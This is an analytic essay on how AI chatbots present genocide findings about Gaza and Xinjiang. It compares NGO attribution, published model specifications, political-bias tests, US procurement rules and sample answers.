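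Researchers could test the effect of NGO citations fairly cheaply, using the same design for readers as for models. Readers would first describe their views on both Gaza and Sudan. Each would then see one paragraph, about one of the two conflicts, that credits a genocide finding to Amnesty, the Lemkin Institute, a UN commission or no one.

The researchers would need about 390 readers per version to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions at a 5 percent significance level. Testing four versions for each of two conflicts would take about 3,100 readers. Finding out whether supporters of each side react differently would take several times as many.

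The researchers should also test what readers learned by asking them whether the ICJ has ruled, whether Human Rights Watch found genocide, and what the two sides disagree about. Otherwise, the version readers rate fairest might seem fair because it tells them so little.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have to choose defaults without this evidence, and some publish their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says they should not steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Where people disagree, models should describe the significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give the strongest arguments for each. They should divide their attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support".

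An answer that only lists human rights groups would break this rule by leaving out the arguments about intent. So would an answer that gives a one-line denial the same weight as a long investigation. But the rule is hard to apply when the most widely accepted view isn't the one with the best evidence, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Most of the genocide scholars who voted on Gaza accept the accusation, while the US government rejects it. For a legal question, the evidence and the quality of the argument should probably matter more than who accepts the accusation.

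OpenAI's rules also mention genocide by name. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should clearly answer that it is wrong. Agreeing that genocide is wrong doesn't help determine whether a particular event *was* genocide.

OpenAI rewrote these rules in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, so the 2025 wording on sources may have changed. The company retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess that they want one.

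*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a new example in which a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer explains how supporters and critics see the decision, while the bad one quietly adopts the critics' framing. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI says users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. By the same logic, a pro-Palestinian activist and an Israeli reservist should get the same account of Amnesty's finding unless they ask for something else.

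thezvi complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases, and genocide is a good illustration. "Supporters say this, critics say that" works for a court decision, because everyone agrees on what the judges decided. It works less well when the two sides disagree about what happened or why, and one of them has much better evidence.

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also promised not to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

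For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. This support is only weak evidence that the rules work, because people can agree that an answer should be objective and still disagree about whether a particular answer on Gaza is objective.

### Anthropic, xAI and the limits of paired tests

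Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar default. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms and usually keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance, or presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence is unequal. Claude should state clear facts plainly even if some readers won't like them. On Gaza, Claude would say plainly that buildings were demolished, but be more careful about why the army demolished them.

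xAI has also published some of Grok's instructions. In July 2025 it told Grok to research current events by finding "diverse sources representing all parties", and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. The instruction to hear all parties would bring in Israel's own arguments, which is useful for judging intent. Applied mechanically, though, it would give the accused government and its accusers equal standing in every conflict. It would also be odd to treat the media's opinions as biased without treating the parties' opinions the same way, since the parties have more at stake.

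Companies test for political bias mostly by comparing answers to paired or reworded questions. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for similar help from opposing political positions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness, about the same as Google's and xAI's leading models at the time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 prompts and scores answers on five measures, including whether they cover one side more fully than the other. OpenAI's test leaves out web search and the choice of sources, which determine whether an answer about Amnesty draws on Amnesty's own report or on the Hanover Institute's page about it.

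*AI Chatbots*, an early review by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), shows where paired tests can go wrong. The ADL asked five chatbots whether Israel is a terrorist state and whether Hamas is a terrorist organization, and expected equally detailed answers. Only Copilot and Deep AI treated both questions similarly. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote more about Israel, while Claude wrote more about Hamas. The differences may have reflected bias, but a fair answer about Israel might need to be longer, because many governments formally list Hamas as a terrorist organization and the question about Israel has no equally simple answer.

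Amnesty found genocide in Gaza and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. A test that rewarded matching answers about the two would push a model to misreport at least one of these findings. A fairer test would check whether, in both cases, the model names the bodies that investigated, gives their conclusions and explains what remains in dispute.

### The American procurement rules

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued rules in December 2025 for the AI models the US government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models. The first is that models must be truthful and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second is that developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological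 judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Attribution seems to fit both principles. If an answer credits the genocide finding to Amnesty, the user can see whose judgment it is. An unattributed "yes" would hide the uncertainty about intent as much as an unattributed "no" would. Agencies can also ask companies for the results of paired-prompt tests and features that make a model cite its sources. But Vought doesn't define "reliable" or mention human rights groups, so a company could comply whether it rated Amnesty's reliability high or low.

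The rules have some force because agencies must let their staff report answers that violate the principles, and they can end a contract if a company refuses to fix the problem. In theory, an official who dislikes an accurate answer about Gaza could report it. The government rejects the genocide accusation against Israel, but the rules don't require models to adopt official positions. The rules cover only federal purchases, exempt national security systems, and expire after two years unless the budget office extends them. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that companies can evaluate their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a weakness here because companies' tests can leave out how models choose sources, as OpenAI's does.

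### The complaint that a list turns advocacy into consensus

A list of human rights groups that found genocide leaves out those that studied the evidence and stopped short of that conclusion, as Human Rights Watch did. This is a better argument against such lists than the claim that the groups are biased. A reader who sees five names can't tell how many other groups stopped short, or how much of their evidence the five share. The list also hides the disagreement about intent. Even if every name is correct, readers may think experts have settled a question that is still open.

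Defenders of such answers can reply that the agreement is real and worth knowing about. Amnesty and B'Tselem collected first-hand evidence, and the UN commission, which isn't an advocacy group, reached the same conclusion. A chatbot that left out these findings to avoid looking partisan would hide some of the most detailed public work on the question.

This reply justifies including the findings, but the critics are right that a list of names is a poor substitute for reasons. A chatbot can meet most of the objection by describing Amnesty as a human rights organization that campaigns as well as investigates, reporting Human Rights Watch's narrower finding, and explaining what evidence the groups infer intent from. It should also use the word "consensus" only when someone has measured expert opinion well, which the genocide scholars' vote did not do because turnout was low.

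### The complaint that every finding gets a denial

People who object to adding "Israel denies this" also have a strong case. Governments accused of genocide almost always deny it, so the denial carries almost no information.

A government's denial of genocide is weak evidence of its innocence. Suppose that innocent governments always deny the accusation and guilty ones deny it 98 percent of the time. Someone who thought guilt was as likely as not before the denial should then lower their estimate from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent. Myanmar denied committing genocide, and the ICJ ruled against it. If an answer gives the denial its own sentence after every finding, readers may think the evidence is evenly split when they have learned only that the accused disagrees.

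News coverage of climate change is the standard example of this problem. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of global warming. Most climate scientists already thought human activity was contributing to it. By following a rule of journalistic fairness, the newspapers misled their readers about the state of the science.

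The comparison with climate change is imperfect because the legal question on Gaza is still open, and some scholars who don't speak for the Israeli government doubt that the evidence proves genocidal intent. Israel's explanations also matter more than an ordinary denial would, because genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the conduct, and that depends on whether the explanations account for that conduct.

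An answer can avoid looking one-sided by giving Israel's argument instead of just its denial. "Israel denies this" barely helps readers, but they can compare "Israel says it was fighting Hamas and let in aid" with the evidence. If there is room for only one sentence on the other side, an independent scholar's objection about intent is often more useful than a spokesperson's reaction.

Answers should also give less space to a denial as evidence and rulings accumulate. For Srebrenica or the Rohingya, an answer should begin with the Court's finding and put any denial in a clause. For Gaza in December 2026, it should give the dispute about intent more room. If the Court rules on Gaza, developers should expect the right answer to change, whichever way the judges decide.

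### Three answers about Gaza

Suppose a user asks, "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" A chatbot could simply list the groups:

> Yes. Amnesty International, B'Tselem, Physicians for Human Rights Israel, Genocide Watch and the Lemkin Institute have all concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.

It could also pair the groups with a denial:

> Amnesty International and B'Tselem accuse Israel of committing genocide in Gaza. Israel denies the accusation and says it is acting in self-defence.

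Or it could attribute each conclusion and explain the dispute:

> The International Court of Justice is hearing a genocide case against Israel and has not ruled either way. Amnesty International (December 2024), B'Tselem (July 2025) and a UN commission of inquiry (September 2025) concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Human Rights Watch found extermination and "acts of genocide" in December 2024 but left open whether Israel had the intent that genocide requires, which is the main point in dispute. The bodies that found genocide infer intent from officials' statements and from conduct such as restricting food and water. Israel says it was fighting Hamas and tried to limit civilian harm. Some legal scholars doubt that the evidence rules out other aims, such as expulsion or collective punishment.

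The ratings for perceived slant in the table are predictions, based loosely on the research about partisans and chatbots.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Likely perceived slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of groups | The names are right, but "Yes" treats their conclusion as settled | Poor: no court, no dates, no dispute | High among supporters of Israel, low among its critics |
| Groups and denial | Accurate, though "accuse" undersells long investigations | Poor: no court and no reasons on either side | Low among casual readers; critics of Israel may see false balance |
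| Attributed conclusions | Accurate | Good, apart from the present situation | Moderate among committed readers on both sides, probably low among others |

The list avoids the common mistake about Human Rights Watch, but it is the most misleading of these answers because it begins with "Yes". Without that word, it would be a correct but selective report of what five groups think.

The answer with the denial might well score best in a quick survey of perceived slant, because it mentions both sides and takes no position. But it seems fair mainly because it contains so little information. It doesn't explain why the groups found genocide, and the claim of self-defence doesn't answer the accusation. This is a good reason not to rely on such a survey alone.

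The attributed answer has weaknesses too. It is about 120 words long, nearly five times the length of the list. It also doesn't quite answer the question, because it cites findings from 2024 and 2025 and the question is about the present. A chatbot with web access should look for later findings, such as Genocide Watch's report of July 2026, and describe the situation since the ceasefire. Some readers may also take the opening sentence about the Court as a hint that the accusation is weak. The phrase "has not ruled either way" is meant to prevent this, and the experiment on readers could test whether it does.

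If a user wants a one-sentence answer, an AI could say, "Amnesty International, B'Tselem and a UN commission have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, Israel disputes this, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled on the question." This leaves out the argument about intent, but it isn't misleading, and the user can ask for more.

### The same form applied to Xinjiang

If the attributed form is fair, it should work for a conflict where the groups reached a different conclusion. For "Is China committing genocide in Xinjiang?", it would produce something like this:

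> No international court has ruled on whether China has committed genocide against the Uyghurs. The International Court of Justice is unlikely to, because China does not accept its jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch found crimes against humanity in 2021 but did not conclude that China was committing genocide. The UN human rights office said in August 2022 that the abuses may amount to crimes against humanity. The US government declared the abuses genocide in January 2021. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, reached the same conclusion that December, based on measures to prevent births. The main dispute is whether China intends to destroy the Uyghurs as a group or to control and assimilate them by force. China denies the accusations and says its camps were vocational centres.

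The form works fairly well. It reports both the grave crimes the two human rights groups found and their caution about the word "genocide". It also explains why there is no ruling, so readers don't mistake a lack of jurisdiction for a lack of evidence.

But the Xinjiang draft is inconsistent with the Gaza draft, because it includes the US government's position and the Gaza draft does not. An answer on Xinjiang needs the US declaration, since it is one of the main reasons people use the word "genocide" there. The Gaza answer should therefore add that the US government rejects the accusation against Israel. Similarly, if the Uyghur Tribunal's opinion belongs in the Xinjiang answer, there is a good case for including the genocide scholars' vote in the Gaza answer.

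These additions would change how slanted the answers look. Supporters of Israel would probably find the Gaza answer fairer if it included the American position, while critics might object that the United States isn't neutral because it arms Israel. The chatbot could mention this briefly, just as it could mention that the United States is China's rival when it reports the American declaration on Xinjiang. No amount of context will satisfy everyone, but a developer can write its rule for choosing sources before looking at their conclusions, then compare its draft answers on several conflicts.
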